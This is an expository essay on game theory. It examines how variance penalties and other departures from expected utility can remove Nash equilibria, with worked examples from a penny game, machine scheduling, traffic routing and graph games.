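The game still has an equilibrium if the prizes are equal (a = b) and the players care only about the probabilities of the payments. In this equilibrium, both players choose each action half the time. Top and Bottom then give Row the same lottery, an even chance of the prize, and so does any mixture of the two. Row therefore has no reason to deviate, even if Row dislikes mixing. The same is true for Column.

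Crawford calls it "somewhat startling" that this equilibrium exists when every neighbouring game with slightly unequal prizes has none. This is consistent with the continuity of best replies, which guarantees that a limit of equilibria is itself an equilibrium, but not that an equilibrium survives a small change in the game. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already worked out when a two-person zero-sum game has an equilibrium of this kind, in which neither player can alter the lottery. Each payoff must appear equally often in every row of the table, and equally often in every column. Rock-paper-scissors meets this condition, since every row and column contains one win, one loss and one draw, but few other games do. Computer scientists have since studied the harder question of how often equilibria disappear in larger games.

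The variance penalty is not strictly quasiconvex, because mixing two different lotteries with the same mean and variance does not increase the penalty. *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games with Vectorial Payoffs* (Ropke, Roijers and colleagues, 2022) has a result that covers this case. It studies games with several kinds of payoff, such as a commuter's speed and comfort, in which players apply a utility function to their average payoff of each kind. If that function is strictly quasiconvex, a player will mix only actions that have the same average payoff of every kind.

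The variance penalty fits this framework if we treat money and the square of money as two currencies. The value of a lottery is then its average money, minus λ times its average squared money, plus λ times the square of its average money. This function is strictly quasiconvex in the two averages. In the penny game, Top gives Row an average of 2q in money and 4q in squared money, while Bottom gives 1 − q in each. No q makes Top and Bottom equal in both averages, so Row never mixes.

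Ropke and colleagues also prove that with quasiconvex functions, the pure equilibria are the same as when players apply the function to each outcome separately. With the variance penalty, the pure equilibria are therefore those of the risk-neutral game if every combination of actions has a nonrandom payoff. In such games, the penalty can remove only equilibria in which at least one player uses a mixed strategy.

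### Exponential utility keeps the equilibrium

It would be natural to blame risk aversion for the missing equilibrium, but an expected utility maximiser can be almost equally averse to risk and have no trouble mixing. Suppose that each player's utility for a payoff x is −exp(−x/2). Economists call this exponential utility with coefficient 1/2. The certain sum that such a player values as much as a lottery is

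−2 ln E[exp(−x/2)],

where E denotes the average over the lottery. If we expand this expression for small risks, it begins with the mean minus a quarter of the variance, exactly the rule that Row and Column have been using. The two rules differ only in later terms, which involve features such as how lopsided the lottery is.

With exponential utility, Row is indifferent between Top and Bottom when q(1 − e⁻¹) = (1 − q)(1 − e^(−1/2)), which gives q = 0.384. Column is indifferent when p(e − 1) = (1 − p)(e^(1/2) − 1), which gives p = 0.274. At q = 0.384, Row values Top, Bottom and every mixture of them the same as a certain payoff of 0.556. The mixed strategies given by these values of p and q form a Nash equilibrium.

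| Decision rule of both players | Probability of Top | Probability of Left | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.333 | 0.333 | Yes |
| Exponential utility, coefficient 1/2 | 0.274 | 0.384 | Yes |
| Variance penalty, λ = 1/4 | 0.283 | 0.393 | No: each player is indifferent at these values but will not mix |

The variance rule approximates exponential utility too coarsely to determine whether a player will mix. When Left has probability 0.393, the variance rule assigns 0.547 to both Top and Bottom, while the exponential player values them at 0.571 and 0.546. The two values for Top differ by 0.024, about twelve times what Row loses by tossing a fair coin. The variance rule omits the later terms of the expansion, which make the exponential player indifferent to mixing.

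The significance of the missing equilibrium therefore depends on why someone uses the variance penalty. An analyst who adopted it as a convenient approximation to exponential utility has found a fault in the approximation, and should go back to exponential utility. The two rules agree exactly for normally distributed payoffs, but this doesn't justify the approximation when players mix, because a mixture of two normal distributions with different means is not normal. If the players do care about variance itself, the equilibrium really is missing, and theorists need something to replace it.

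### Equilibrium in beliefs

Crawford proposed changing the definition of equilibrium rather than the assumptions about the players. In a mixed Nash equilibrium, Row is as uncertain as Column about what Row will do, at least until Row makes the draw. Crawford considers this requirement arbitrary because only Column needs to be uncertain about Row's action. If Column knew it, Column could exploit it.

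In an equilibrium in beliefs, everyone else shares the same belief about each player's action, and that belief gives weight only to strategies that are best replies for the player, given the player's own belief about the others. In the penny game with the variance penalty, Column believes that Row will play Top with probability 0.283, and Row believes that Column will play Left with probability 0.393. Given Row's belief, Top and Bottom are both best replies, so Column may give weight to both. Given Column's belief, the same is true of Left and Right. Neither player randomizes, and Row may already have decided on Bottom.

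No other beliefs form an equilibrium. If Column were sure of Row's action, Column would have a single best reply, Row would foresee it, and Row's best reply to it would be the other action. Each player must therefore be unsure of the other's action. This requires both players to be indifferent between their own actions, and each is indifferent at only one probability of the other's action.

To show that such beliefs exist in every finite game whose players have continuous preferences, Crawford constructs a "convexified game". For any player and any value v, the strategies worth at least v to that player may form a set with gaps. Crawford fills the gaps by adding every mixture of strategies in the set. Doing this for every v produces a new ranking of strategies, which is quasiconcave because the set of strategies ranked at or above any given level has no gaps. For Row at q = 0.393, only Top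 and Bottom are worth at least 0.547. Filling the gap adds every mixture of the two, so Row is willing to mix in the convexified game.

The new rankings are still continuous, so the usual existence theorem applies and the convexified game has a Nash equilibrium. In that equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply under the new ranking, so it is an average of strategies that are best replies under the original one. If we treat these averages as the other players' beliefs, the Nash equilibrium of the convexified game becomes an equilibrium in beliefs of the original game. The same argument works in reverse, so the two kinds of equilibrium always coincide. The argument requires continuity, which the quantile rule lacks.

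If all players have quasiconcave preferences, their best responses have no gaps to fill, and equilibrium in beliefs is the same as Nash equilibrium. All expected utility maximisers have such preferences, so the new definition changes nothing in the standard theory. A player who strictly likes mixing will still mix in an equilibrium in beliefs, but only because of that preference. Crawford sees this as an answer to the common complaint that business people do not randomise.

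The new equilibrium also responds to changes in the game much as the old one does. Suppose a sponsor adds 0.5 to Row's larger prize, while Column still pays 2. Top becomes more attractive to Row, so the probability of Left falls from 0.393 to 0.373. The probability of Top stays at 0.283 because it depends only on Column's preferences. Risk-neutral players would show the same pattern, but the probability of Left would fall by more, from 0.333 to 0.286. The fall is smaller when Row penalises variance because the larger prize also brings more risk.

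Crawford shows that this resemblance is fairly general for players who dislike mixing. It can fail for players who strictly like mixing, although their games have ordinary Nash equilibria. For these players, a change in Row's prize may alter Row's own probabilities as well as Column's, and either may move in the opposite direction from what expected utility predicts.

Later theorists have used equilibrium in beliefs when a decision rule left them without a Nash equilibrium. *A solution concept for games with altruism and cooperation* (2013) uses it to guarantee that the cooperative equilibria it defines exist in every finite game. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, use it for simulated contests between AI agents that maximise expected utility and players who follow prospect theory. These players judge results as gains or losses from a reference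 point, give losses extra weight and distort probabilities, and they may like some mixtures and dislike others. Waldner and colleagues rely on an existence theorem from Leclerc's dissertation, which also allows the reference point to depend on how the game is played.

### Which action will Row take?

An equilibrium in beliefs does not determine what anyone will do. Row may play Top or Bottom, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either. Crawford accepts this, but replies that the choice makes no difference to how well off Row expects to be.

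Expected utility theory has much the same gap, but a risk-neutral Row loses nothing by using a random device with the equilibrium probabilities. A variance-penalising Row who did so would lose 0.0016.

We can interpret the probabilities as shares of a large population of Rows, in which 28.3% always play Top and the rest always play Bottom. A Column who meets a random Row faces the same uncertainty as in the equilibrium. This interpretation suits a market with many anonymous traders better than a contest between two firms that know each other well. It does not explain how the population reached those proportions, since every Row is indifferent between Top and Bottom.

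John Harsanyi suggested in 1973 that small private differences between players could make Row's choice look random to Column, if each Row player leans slightly towards one action and Column cannot observe that leaning. Crawford warns that for players who violate independence, such private information interacts with preferences in complicated ways, so Harsanyi's result does not automatically apply to them.

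Row might also mix out of caution. Suppose Row fears that Column will discover Row's strategy, but not the result of any random draw. A pure strategy could then leave Row with nothing. If Row instead plays Top with probability 0.393, the position is worth at least 0.545 to Row whatever Column does, only 0.002 less than the 0.547 Row gets in the equilibrium in beliefs. Even a player who dislikes mixing may accept that small loss for the protection.

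For risk-neutral players, the safest strategy is also the equilibrium strategy, which is to play Top with probability one-third. With the variance penalty, Row's safest strategy is to play Top with a probability higher than 0.283, the probability Column assigns to Top in equilibrium. The two differ because Row's and Column's dislike of risk do not cancel out, so the game is zero-sum in money but not in value. They also differ for players with exponential utility, so the missing Nash equilibrium is not the cause.

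### Where shared beliefs come from

The other main worry is why Row and Column should hold these particular beliefs. Assuming that both are rational, that each knows the other is, and so on, does not rule out any action in the penny game. Top is a best reply if Row thinks Left is likely enough, and Bottom is a best reply otherwise. Each of Column's actions is likewise a best reply to some belief about Row's action.

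*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) shows that the beliefs of two players who maximise expected utility form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational and knows what the other believes. Suppose that Column assigns positive probability to Top. Column knows that Row is rational, and knows Row's payoffs and Row's belief about Column. Top must therefore be a best reply to that belief, or Column would have ruled it out. The same reasoning applies to every action that either player thinks the other might play.

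The argument uses expected utility only in its last step. If every action to which Column assigns positive probability is a best reply, then under expected utility the mixture of those actions is also a best reply, and the beliefs form a Nash equilibrium. This inference fails for players who dislike mixing, but the earlier steps still show that beliefs assign positive probability only to best replies, which is the definition of an equilibrium in beliefs.

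*Epistemic conditions for equilibrium in beliefs without independence* (1996) formally extends the 1995 result to a large class of preferences outside expected utility. Volij (1993), in *Rationality Without the Reduction Axiom*, had already extended an earlier version to players who do not multiply the probabilities of successive lotteries, and concluded that such results do not depend on one particular definition of rationality. Epstein (1997), in *Preference, Rationalizability and Equilibrium*, examines what follows from common knowledge of rationality when rational players need not maximise expected utility.

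These results give the two kinds of equilibrium similar support, but they assume that players know each other's beliefs without explaining how. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows what statistics the salesman has about customers' bargaining, and therefore knows what he expects of her, but they say they do not want to make too much of this story. With three or more players, the results need stronger assumptions. The players' beliefs must differ only because their information differs, and everyone must know everyone's beliefs, know that everyone knows them, and so on.

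In *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, Dekel and Gul point out that being certain of each other's beliefs is a stronger condition than it sounds. Two people can both be certain of something false, but since each player knows their own beliefs, players who are both certain what those beliefs are must be right. Because this condition is needed, Dekel and Gul have some doubts about Nash equilibrium with two players and serious doubts with more than two. They would rather justify equilibrium by theories of learning or evolution.

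In the penny game, the probability of Left at which Row is indifferent depends on how averse Row is to risk. It is 0.333 for a risk-neutral Row and 0.393 for this Row. With the variance penalty, the players therefore need to know each other's λ as well as the payments, and λ is harder to learn because it isn't given in the rules of a game, as the payments may be.

In *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) assume less about what players know but rely more on linearity. They consider which actions are plausible in a game and in every smaller game made by deleting actions. They require that each player's plausible actions are all best replies to a single belief, and that plausible actions stay plausible when implausible ones are deleted. In almost all two-person zero-sum games, these conditions select exactly the actions that the players use in the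 unique Nash equilibrium. The conditions do not determine the probabilities of these actions, or require anyone to randomise or to know that the other player is rational.

Brandl and Brandt assume that a rational player avoids dominated strategies, meaning those that do worse than some other strategy against every action of the opponent. Under expected utility, a strategy is undominated exactly when it is a best reply to some belief. With a variance penalty, a strategy can be undominated without being a best reply to any belief. For example, Row's even mixture is worth 0.75 against Left and 0.4375 against Right. Playing Top more often does worse against Right and playing it less often does worse against Left, so no strategy beats the even mixture against both. Yet Row would not choose it under any belief. To apply to such players, Brandl and Brandt's argument would have to start from best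 replies, and it would then lead towards equilibria in beliefs rather than Nash equilibria.

### Do people dislike mixing?

Whether this matters in practice depends on how many people have preferences like Row's. In the experiment by Coombs and Huang that Crawford cites, people ranked two lotteries and a third made by randomising between them. Under expected utility, the mixture should never come strictly first or strictly last, but 45% of observations conflicted with this. About 27% of all observations fitted a strict preference for mixing, and about 18% fitted a strict dislike of it.

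An earlier experiment by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak found that some people chose at random between lotteries, which a player who dislikes mixing would not do. But its design could detect violations of linearity only by people who like mixing. Three experiments in the late 1980s, by Camerer, by Chew and Waller, and by Conlisk, all found strong evidence against independence. The violations were divided about equally between liking and disliking mixtures.

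An even division is hard to interpret because guessing would also produce one. People who ranked three lotteries at random would put the mixture first a third of the time and last a third of the time, violating linearity in 67% of cases. The 45% that Coombs and Huang found is well below this, so their subjects were not simply guessing, but some of the violations may have been mistakes about lotteries that seemed nearly equal. The experiments give little support for assuming either that all players are quasiconcave, as an existence proof would require, or that everyone is like the variance-penalising Row.

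Someone who satisfies expected utility might also appear to dislike mixing if they must make another decision before a risk is settled. David Kreps and Evan Porteus showed that such people rank lotteries in a quasiconvex way when we leave that decision out of the description. Someone who knows which lottery they face can plan for it, but they can't do so if a coin toss picks the lottery after they have made their plan.

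The variance penalty can arise from a fine for inaccurate forecasts. Suppose Row maximises expected value but must forecast the winnings before play and pay a fine of λ times the squared error. The best forecast is the mean, which makes the average fine λ times the variance, so Row values each lottery at its mean minus λ times its variance, as before. If Row chooses an action before forecasting, the best forecast is 0.786 for Top and 0.607 for Bottom. If Row forecasts first and then tosses a fair coin to choose the action, a single forecast of 0.696 has to serve for both, and Row loses the same 0.002 found earlier.

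If we include the forecast in the game and require Column to make one too, the Nash equilibrium returns. Row draws Top with probability 0.283, Column draws Left with probability 0.393, and each then makes the forecast that suits the draw. The equilibrium in beliefs has the same probabilities, but here they describe ordinary mixed strategies. Players who dislike variance for its own sake make no forecast that we could add to the game, but it still matters whether their penalty covers the uncertainty from their own draw. Some learning algorithms use a penalty that leaves this uncertainty out, so players who use them have no reason to avoid mixing.

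## Choosing machines and roads under a variance penalty

The penny game has no equilibrium under a variance penalty because both players would have to choose at random, which adds variance. Games in which people share machines can also lack an equilibrium, because each user's risk comes from the random choices of the others. Drivers who share roads mostly avoid this problem because their risk comes from weather and accidents, and none of them needs to choose at random.

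In both settings the players have costs, such as hours of delay, so they minimise expected cost plus λ times the variance. Multiplying every cost by −1 turns this into the rule from the penny game.

### Three jobs on two machines

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara must each run a job on one of two machines. When two jobs share a machine, Ben's delays Ann's, Cara's delays Ben's, and Ann's delays Cara's. The delay is 1 hour on the first machine and 2 hours on the second. With three people and two machines, at least two must share, and one of those two would avoid a delay by moving. The game therefore has no equilibrium in pure strategies.

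If the players are risk-neutral, the game has a mixed equilibrium in which each uses the first machine with probability 2/3. Ann then expects a delay of 2/3 of an hour on either machine, so she is willing to mix.

With a variance penalty of any size, Ann will mix only if the two machines give her the same expected delay and the same variance. The expected delays are equal only when Ben uses the first machine with probability 2/3, and then the variance is 2/9 on the first machine and 8/9 on the second. So Ann will not mix if Ben does. If Ben doesn't mix, Ann picks the machine he is not using. The same reasoning applies to Ben and Cara, so nobody mixes and the game has no equilibrium.

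This is a small case of the scheduling games that Mavronicolas and Monien introduced in *Minimizing Expectation Plus Variance* (2015), where a job may delay different people by different amounts. If every job causes less delay on the first machine than on the second, a player will mix only when nobody who can delay that player is mixing. As with Ann, mixing requires the variance to be the same on both machines. The variance on each machine is a sum of contributions from the people who mix, and every contribution is smaller on the first machine, so the two variances can be equal only if both are zero.

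If both machines caused a 1-hour delay, everyone mixing evenly would be an equilibrium, because both machines would give Ann the same lottery. Mavronicolas and Monien found a general way to alter a game on two identical machines that removes every mixed equilibrium without adding a pure one. If the original game has no pure equilibrium, the altered game has no equilibrium, pure or mixed.

They also give examples of mixed equilibria that exist only with the penalty. This can happen because a player who dislikes variance may avoid a machine whose delay is shorter on average but less predictable, while a risk-neutral player would switch to it.

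### Why mixed equilibria are rare

Fiat and Papadimitriou showed that these examples are typical. Suppose players maximise payoffs and their rule is strictly convex, so that a mixture of two different lotteries is always worth less than the weighted average of their values. If all the payoffs in a game are then drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that the game has an equilibrium in which anyone mixes is zero.

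The proof starts with a player whose payoffs are all different. Two of that player's actions can never give the same lottery, whatever the others do. If the player mixed two or more actions in equilibrium, strict convexity would make the mixture worth less than the average value of those actions, because their lotteries differ. The mixture would then be worth less than the best of those actions, and the player would do better to switch to it, so the mixture can't be part of an equilibrium. With probability one, random payoffs are all different and the proof applies.

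The variance penalty does not quite fit this theorem, since mixing some different lotteries adds no penalty. Mavronicolas and Monien point out this gap and note that an earlier theorem by Brautbar and colleagues fills it. We can see why the conclusion still holds by counting equations. Each extra action that a player mixes must match the others in both mean and variance, which adds two equations but only one unknown, the action's probability. If any player mixes, there are therefore more equations than unknowns, and such a system usually has no solution. Risk-neutral players need only equal means, so the numbers of equations and unknowns are equal.

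That leaves pure equilibria, which many games lack. If two players have n actions each and all payoffs are independent random draws, each of the n² pairs of actions is an equilibrium with probability 1/n², so the average number of pure equilibria is one. The chance of having none is 12.5% with two actions each and approaches 1/e, about 37%, as n grows. Fiat and Papadimitriou conclude that about 37% of games have no equilibrium when players are risk-averse. Random zero-sum games lack a pure equilibrium more often, a third of the time with two actions each and 70% of the time with three.

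The lack of an equilibrium matters less when players can come close to one. In the penny game, with λ = 1/4, Row could gain only 0.0016 by switching from the approximate equilibrium. But Fiat and Papadimitriou say that with λ = 1 it is easy to choose prizes for which some player can always gain about 10% of the total value by switching. They expect players in such games to change strategies constantly.

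A trusted device can restore a kind of equilibrium by drawing an action for each player and showing it only to that player. If nobody gains by disobeying, this is a correlated equilibrium. In the penny game, the device could independently draw Top with probability 0.283 and Left with probability 0.393, the probabilities in the equilibrium in beliefs. A Row who is shown Top still thinks that Left has probability 0.393, so Top is a best reply and Row obeys. Mavronicolas and Monien report a proof by Brautbar and colleagues that a correlated equilibrium always exists under the variance penalty, provided that players judge their risk after they see the advice. Fiat and Papadimitriou found that even a correlated equilibrium may not exist when players value a lottery at the average of its best and worst payoffs.

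### How hard it is to tell

A game with risk-neutral players always has an equilibrium. With a variance penalty, deciding whether a game has one is NP-hard. Nobody knows a fast method for deciding this, and such a method would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

Fiat and Papadimitriou sketched a proof that turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a game that has an equilibrium exactly when the puzzle has a solution. In the puzzle, the solver must make each statement true or false so that every condition on a list is met. Each condition can be met in any of three ways, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". In the game, the players are in equilibrium if they mix evenly over a set of truth values that meets every condition. If their truth values break a condition, a player gains by switching to the action that stands for that condition. Players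 who leave this part of the game end up in a version of the penny game, which has no equilibrium.

The sketch contained errors. Mavronicolas and Monien say that Fiat and Papadimitriou acknowledged this in correspondence and believed they could repair the proof, but had not done so. Mavronicolas and Monien supplied the first full proofs. They showed that the problem is hard even with two players, and with many players who have only two actions each. Both results hold whether the penalty is on the variance or the standard deviation.

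These results concern the worst cases. Almost all two-player games have no mixed equilibrium under the penalty, so a computer can determine whether an equilibrium exists by checking each pair of actions. The hard two-player games have many repeated payoffs, as rock-paper-scissors does. Repeated payoffs are unlikely in a random payoff table but common in games that people design.

### Drivers on uncertain roads

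Now suppose many drivers travel between two towns by either of two roads. The first road takes 1.25x hours with certainty, where x is the share of drivers who use it. The second takes 1 hour on average however many drivers use it, with a variance of 1.

Risk-neutral drivers split 80% to 20% between the first and second roads, and both roads take 1 hour on average. With λ = 1/4, drivers treat the second road as taking 1 + 1/4 = 1.25 hours, so they keep moving to the first road until all of them are on it and it also takes 1.25 hours. *The Burden of Risk Aversion in Mean-Risk Selfish Routing* (Nikolova and Stier-Moses, 2014) uses a general version of this example to show how risk aversion can lengthen journeys.

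In this case, switching roads helps nobody, even by the drivers' own standard. When 80% of drivers used the first road, they had a cost of 1, and the other 20% had a cost of 1.25, including the penalty. Now everyone has a cost of 1.25, because each driver who switched avoided a risk but slowed down everyone already on the first road.

Both traffic patterns are equilibria of the kind that John Wardrop described in 1952, in which no route in use is worse than any other available route by the drivers' criterion. The penalty does not prevent such an equilibrium because each driver picks one route and does not need to randomize, even if the equilibrium puts 80% of drivers on one road. With so many drivers, the shares can take any value, and each route's penalized delay changes smoothly as the shares change. If delays on different roads are independent, their variances add up along a route, so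 we can add λ times the variance to each road's average delay and treat the result as an ordinary traffic problem.

The amount of traffic each user controls matters too. *A Mean-Risk Model for the Stochastic Traffic Assignment Problem* (Nikolova and Stier-Moses, 2011) also considers a limited number of large users, such as haulage firms, each of which sends all its traffic by one route and faces a standard-deviation penalty. If the uncertainty on each road is fixed, the penalty works like a fixed toll on each route, and an equilibrium in pure strategies always exists. If the uncertainty grows with traffic, a pure-strategy equilibrium may not exist.

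Nikolova and Stier-Moses add that this last game still has a mixed equilibrium, by Nash's theorem. That is correct if each firm calculates the penalised cost of every traffic pattern and then averages those costs over everyone's random choices. If a firm instead applied the penalty to all its uncertainty, including that from its own and the other firms' random choices, it would be in Ann's position, and Nash's theorem would not apply.

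### Standard deviations along a route

Drivers may find a standard-deviation penalty more natural than a variance penalty, because the first is in minutes and the second is in squared minutes. If delays are normally distributed, a driver who allows the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations has a 95% chance of arriving on time. People make roughly this calculation when they allow extra time to catch a flight.

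However, standard deviations do not add along a route. If two stretches of road have independent delays with standard deviations of 3 and 4 minutes, the whole route has a standard deviation of √(9 + 16) = 5 minutes, because a long delay on one stretch is often partly offset by a short delay on the other.

This can change which road is best. Suppose a driver judges routes by the mean time plus one standard deviation, and can start either on a road that always takes 10 minutes or on one that takes 8 on average with a standard deviation of 3. If the journey ends there, the first road is better, at 10 against 11. But if both roads lead to a further stretch that takes 20 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 4, the totals are 34 and 33, and the second road is better. With a variance penalty of λ = 1/4, the first road is better by 0.25 in both cases.

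The usual shortest-route methods assume that every part of a best route is itself a best route. This isn't always true with a standard-deviation penalty, so those methods fail. In 2011, Nikolova and Stier-Moses knew of no method guaranteed to find a driver's best route in polynomial time, even with all other traffic held fixed.

### How much delay risk aversion can add

Nikolova and Stier-Moses compared the average delay in the equilibrium of risk-averse drivers with the average delay if the same drivers were risk-neutral. They call the largest possible ratio the price of risk aversion. For drivers who share a starting point, a destination and a value of λ, they showed that with a variance penalty it is at most

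1 + λκη.

Here κ is the largest ratio of variance to average delay on any road in the risk-averse equilibrium, and η depends on the shape of the network and is at most half the number of junctions. In the two-road example, λκ = 1/4 and η = 1, so the bound is 1.25, exactly the increase we found.

To prove the bound, they compare the two traffic patterns and look for a path from start to finish that runs forwards only along roads the risk-averse drivers use no more than the risk-neutral ones do, and backwards only along roads they use more. Such a path always exists. If it never runs backwards, its average delay in the risk-averse equilibrium is no greater than the risk-neutral drivers' average delay in theirs. Risk-averse drivers would switch to this path if it had a lower total of average delay plus variance penalty than their own routes, so their average delay is at most 1 + λκ times that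 of the risk-neutral drivers. If the path does run backwards, η is the number of separate forward stretches, and each stretch can add λκ to that factor.

Networks built only by joining roads end to end or side by side have η = 1. A shortcut between two routes can raise it to 2. For example, suppose each of two routes has a congested road, which takes 0.2x hours when a share x of drivers use it, and an uncertain road, which takes 1 hour on average. A shortcut that always takes 0.9 hours lets drivers use both congested roads and avoid both uncertain ones. If λκ = 0.1, risk-neutral drivers ignore the shortcut and take 1.1 hours on average. Risk-averse drivers all use it and take 1.3 hours, which is 18% longer, close to the bound of 20%.

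The bound does not depend on how quickly roads become congested, but without a limit on κ, the price of risk aversion is unbounded. Nikolova and Stier-Moses argue that κ is limited on real roads, partly because traffic that is barely moving has little room to vary. They measure the harm by average delay, reasoning that a planner cares about the long run. A planner who also cared about late arrivals would treat some of the extra time as a trade-off for greater reliability.

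### The case for the penalty

Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility*, describe Markowitz's approach as the most widely recognised framework for business decisions, although most theorists regard expected utility as the standard of rationality. Firms use Markowitz's approach to decide whether to build a factory, and fund managers use it to decide how many oil shares to hold.

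One reason to use a variance penalty is that it needs little information. To find the mean and variance of any portfolio of 100 shares, an investor needs 100 means, 100 variances and 4,950 covariances, which measure how pairs of shares move together. Expected utility may require the probability of every combination of 100 returns, which nobody could estimate.

The variance penalty also closely approximates the exponential utility from the penny game when risks are small. With λ = 1/4, a 10% chance of winning 0.10 is worth 0.009775 under the penalty and 0.009778 under the exponential utility. An investor who rebalances often and faces small risks each time loses almost nothing by using the simpler rule. Markowitz devoted his 1990 Nobel lecture to comparing his methods with expected utility, and he denied that accepting or rejecting one required doing the same with the other.

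### Borch's objection

For large risks, the approximation can give absurd results. Suppose someone offers a player with λ = 1/4 a free ticket with a 10% chance of winning 10. The ticket has a mean of 1 and a variance of 9, so the player values it at 1 − 9/4 = −1.25 and refuses it, even though it cannot lose money. The player would refuse the ticket at any chance of winning below 60%. Under exponential utility, the original ticket is worth 0.21.

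The Norwegian insurance theorist Karl Borch argued in 1969 that this kind of failure is unavoidable. Johnstone and Lindley illustrate his argument with two tickets, each decided by a fair coin. Ticket A pays 25 or loses 5, and ticket B pays 45 or loses 5. Ticket B is plainly better. But A has a mean of 10 and a variance of 225, while B has a mean of 20 and a variance of 625, so someone with λ = 1/40 values both at 4.375. Anyone with a larger λ prefers A. Borch showed how to construct such a pair from any two different combinations of mean and variance that a person claims to value equally. He said he would keep teaching the mean-variance method but would warn students that it "must not be taken seriously and applied in practice".

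Johnstone and Lindley think Borch went too far in saying that nobody could be indifferent between two such combinations. His argument shows only that a person can't reasonably be indifferent between *every* pair of lotteries with those means and variances. They also describe a reply by David Baron, who pointed out that someone with a quadratic utility function judges lotteries by mean and variance alone and satisfies all the axioms of expected utility. For instance, a person with utility 70x − x² is indifferent between tickets A and B.

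The drawback of Baron's reply is that this person's utility peaks at 35 and is the same for 45 as for 25. They are indifferent between the tickets because they have no use for the extra 20. Quadratic utility is therefore sensible only when all payoffs lie below the peak. The reply also doesn't help the players of the penny game, since no quadratic utility reproduces their rule.

A better defence is to limit the size of the payoffs. If a player's best and worst payoffs differ by no more than 1/(2λ), the penalty never favours a dominated lottery. With λ = 1/4 the limit is 2, so the penny game stays within it. Above the limit, the penalty can favour a dominated lottery. For example, the player values a 10% chance of 3 at 0.0975 but a 10% chance of 4 at only 0.04.

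Nikolova and Stier-Moses suggest that it is sometimes reasonable to choose a dominated route. The driver of a long-distance bus with nowhere to park if it arrives early might prefer a slow, predictable route to one that is usually faster and never slower. But we could include the trouble of arriving early in the payoffs. The slow route would then no longer be dominated, and an expected utility maximiser might choose it too.

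### Semideviation and other repairs

A player with a variance penalty rejects the free ticket because variance counts unexpectedly good results as risk. One repair is to penalise only results below the mean. The semideviation of a lottery is the average amount by which its result falls short of the mean, counting results above the mean as zero. The free ticket has a mean of 1 and falls short by 1 with probability 0.9, so its semideviation is 0.9. A player who subtracts half the semideviation from the mean values the ticket at 0.55.

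If no payoff in a lottery is below zero, the shortfall cannot exceed the mean, so this player never gives the lottery a negative value. More generally, a player who subtracts the semideviation times a constant between zero and one never prefers a lottery to one that dominates it.

The repair does not restore the equilibrium of the penny game. If both players subtract half the semideviation, Column is indifferent between Left and Right when Row plays Top with probability 0.298. Either action is then worth −0.806 to Column, but a coin toss between them is worth −0.812. Column therefore never mixes. Row would sometimes like to mix, but an equilibrium needs both players to mix.

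Penalising the standard deviation makes the rule independent of the units of payment, but it does not fully answer Borch's objection. With λ = 1/4, a player would refuse any free ticket with a chance of winning below 1 in 17, however large the prize.

| Rule | Value of a free 10% chance of 10 | Can it favour a dominated lottery? | Nash equilibrium in the penny game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1 | No | Yes |
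| Variance penalty, λ = 1/4 | −1.25 | Yes | No |
| Standard-deviation penalty, λ = 1/4 | 0.25 | Yes | No |
| Half the semideviation | 0.55 | No | No |
| Exponential utility, coefficient 1/2 | 0.21 | No | Yes |

Banks often use another measure, expected shortfall, which is the average of the worst 5% of results. It respects dominance, but a mixture is never worth more than the weighted average of its parts, because the worst 5% of its results are at least as bad as a blend of the worst 5% from each part. Nash's proof therefore does not apply.

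Exponential utility does best on both tests. When delays are independent, its version for costs also adds up along a route, as the variance does. But computing it requires the whole distribution of payoffs, so the investor with 100 shares loses the convenience of using the variance. Because it is a form of expected utility, it also cannot describe someone who makes the Allais choices.

### Games on graphs

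Computer scientists also use exponential utility in longer games, under the name "entropic risk". In a graph game, a token moves from point to point along arrows. At some points a player chooses the next arrow, and at others the arrow is chosen at random. The game ends if the token reaches a final point, which gives each player a payoff. Brice (2025) explains in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* that such games can represent programs or protocols whose parts have different aims.

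Entropic risk values a lottery with payoff x at −(1/ρ) ln E[exp(−ρx)]. The exponential players in the penny game used this rule with ρ = 1/2. *Finding equilibria* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2025) compares a sure dollar with a 1 in 40 chance of $40. Both are worth $1 to a risk-neutral player. A cautious player with ρ = 0.1 values the gamble at about $0.25, and an adventurous one with ρ = −0.1 values it at $8.50.

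Because this is expected utility, we can replace each payoff with its utility and look for an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Brice and colleagues use this to show that an equilibrium exists whenever no payoff is negative. They then ask whether a game has an equilibrium in which each player's value falls within a chosen range, which an engineer might want to know before relying on a protocol. This problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every game. Michael Ummels and Dominik Wojtczak had already proved the same for risk-neutral players in games with ten or more players, so risk aversion is not the cause.

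Brice and colleagues make the problem solvable by considering only extreme attitudes to risk. An extreme pessimist values a lottery at the worst payoff that has any chance of occurring, and an extreme optimist at the best. These are the limits of entropic risk as ρ becomes very large in either direction. The problem is NP-complete for such players, and solvable in polynomial time if all of them are optimists. Extreme attitudes make it easier because only the set of possible payoffs matters, not their exact probabilities.

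In one of their examples, two pessimists take turns choosing whether to leave a loop or stay in it. Whoever leaves gets 1 and the other gets 2, but both get nothing if neither ever leaves. No equilibrium gives both players a value of 1. Each player would have to be the one who leaves with some probability, so one of them would have to randomise in private. That player could then act as if the draw had favoured them and be sure of 2. The equilibrium does exist if a coin that both can see decides who should leave. A player who refuses to leave then gains nothing, because the other refuses too.

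For extreme attitudes, Brice and colleagues also guarantee an equilibrium when no payoff is negative, but only in games where players move one at a time. In the penny game, where the players move together, two extreme pessimists have no equilibrium, even if we add 2 to all of Column's payoffs so that none is negative. If Row mixes, Column's worst result is a loss of 2 from Left and 1 from Right, so Column plays Right for certain. If Row doesn't mix, Column also has a single best reply. Column therefore never mixes, and, as before, one of the players always wants to switch. Two extreme optimists do have an equilibrium, in which both mix in any proportions. Row's best possible result is then 2 and Column's is to pay nothing, and neither could get a better one by changing strategy.

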